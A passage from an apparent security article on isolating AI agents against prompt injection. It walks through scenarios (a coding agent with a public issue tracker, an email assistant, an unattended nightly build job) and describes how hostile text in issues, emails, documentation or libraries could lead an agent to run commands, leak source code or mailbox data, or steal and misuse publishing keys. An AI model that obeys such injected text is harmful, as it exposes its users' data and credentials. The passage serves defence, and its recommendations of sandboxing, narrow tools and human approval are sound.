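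Hostile text could still arrive in a library's documentation or an error message. If the model followed it, the attacker could run commands in the container, but without the cloud key or open network access. The attacker could also get source code out of the container through a comment on the tracker, but only colleagues would see it.

A mistake is the more likely problem, and Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a useful remedy in its checkpoints. These are off by default. When enabled, they save the project before file edits and destructive commands so that the user can restore it. Checkpoints help if the developer notices that a file has been deleted, but they can't undo the theft of a key.

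### Public issues

The running example has a public tracker, so anyone can write text that the agent reads. Under Nous Research's rule, the agent therefore needs whole-process isolation. The developer could instead try to meet the four conditions. If all four held, the cloud key would be as well protected from an attacker as it would be under whole-process isolation.

These conditions are hard to maintain. A plugin update, a new MCP server or a changed editor setting could break one without a visible sign, and an attacker can keep filing issues until that happens. A sandbox around the whole agent needs less upkeep because new components start inside it. Its weakness is that the harness's own keys are inside it too, but that is easier to manage here because the developer can use a separate model key with a low spending limit.

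The best arrangement for this developer is therefore to run the whole agent in a container or microVM that holds no cloud key, and to use the shell sandbox as an inner layer. The tracker token still needs narrow permissions, because both modes leave the connection to the tracker open.

### An email assistant

An assistant that reads and answers email may have no shell, in which case terminal-level isolation protects nothing. Even with a shell, the most valuable data is usually in the mailbox, which an attacker can reach through the mail tool. Whole-process isolation doesn't protect the mailbox either, because the mailbox belongs to *F*(*c*) for the mail tool, which has to work. Whole-process isolation still protects the rest of the computer, which the assistant needs because anyone can send it a message.

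Nous Research's Hermes Agent can take instructions by email and ignores unknown senders by default. This limits who can command the agent, but a permitted sender's message may still be unsafe because that person may forward something a stranger wrote.

The main protection has to come from narrower tools. Ubl and Arora recommend giving a support agent a tool for one customer's data rather than one that accepts any customer's number, because an injection can change the number. Similarly, the assistant could have a tool that replies only to the current sender. But if the sender is the attacker, that reply may still leak data. A safer assistant would read only the current conversation while drafting a reply and let the user send it.

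### An unattended build job

Suppose a company runs an unattended agent every night to update a project's libraries, fix whatever breaks and publish the result. Each new library may contain hostile text or code. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for this kind of work, and it tells users who turn off all permission prompts to isolate the entire process.

Many build jobs already run on temporary machines, which gives them whole-process isolation but may leave the network open. E2B, which offers a ready-made cloud sandbox for Hermes Agent, allows internet access by default, so customers have to add their own network rules to restrict it.

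The more serious weakness is the publishing key. If the key is in the job's environment, any library the agent tests can read it, as in Anthropic's original design for Managed Agents. A broker would prevent the key from being stolen, but the agent could still publish a harmful release through the broker. The company should split the job in two. The agent would work in a sandbox with no publishing rights and produce a proposed change. A separate job would hold the key and start only after a person had approved the change.
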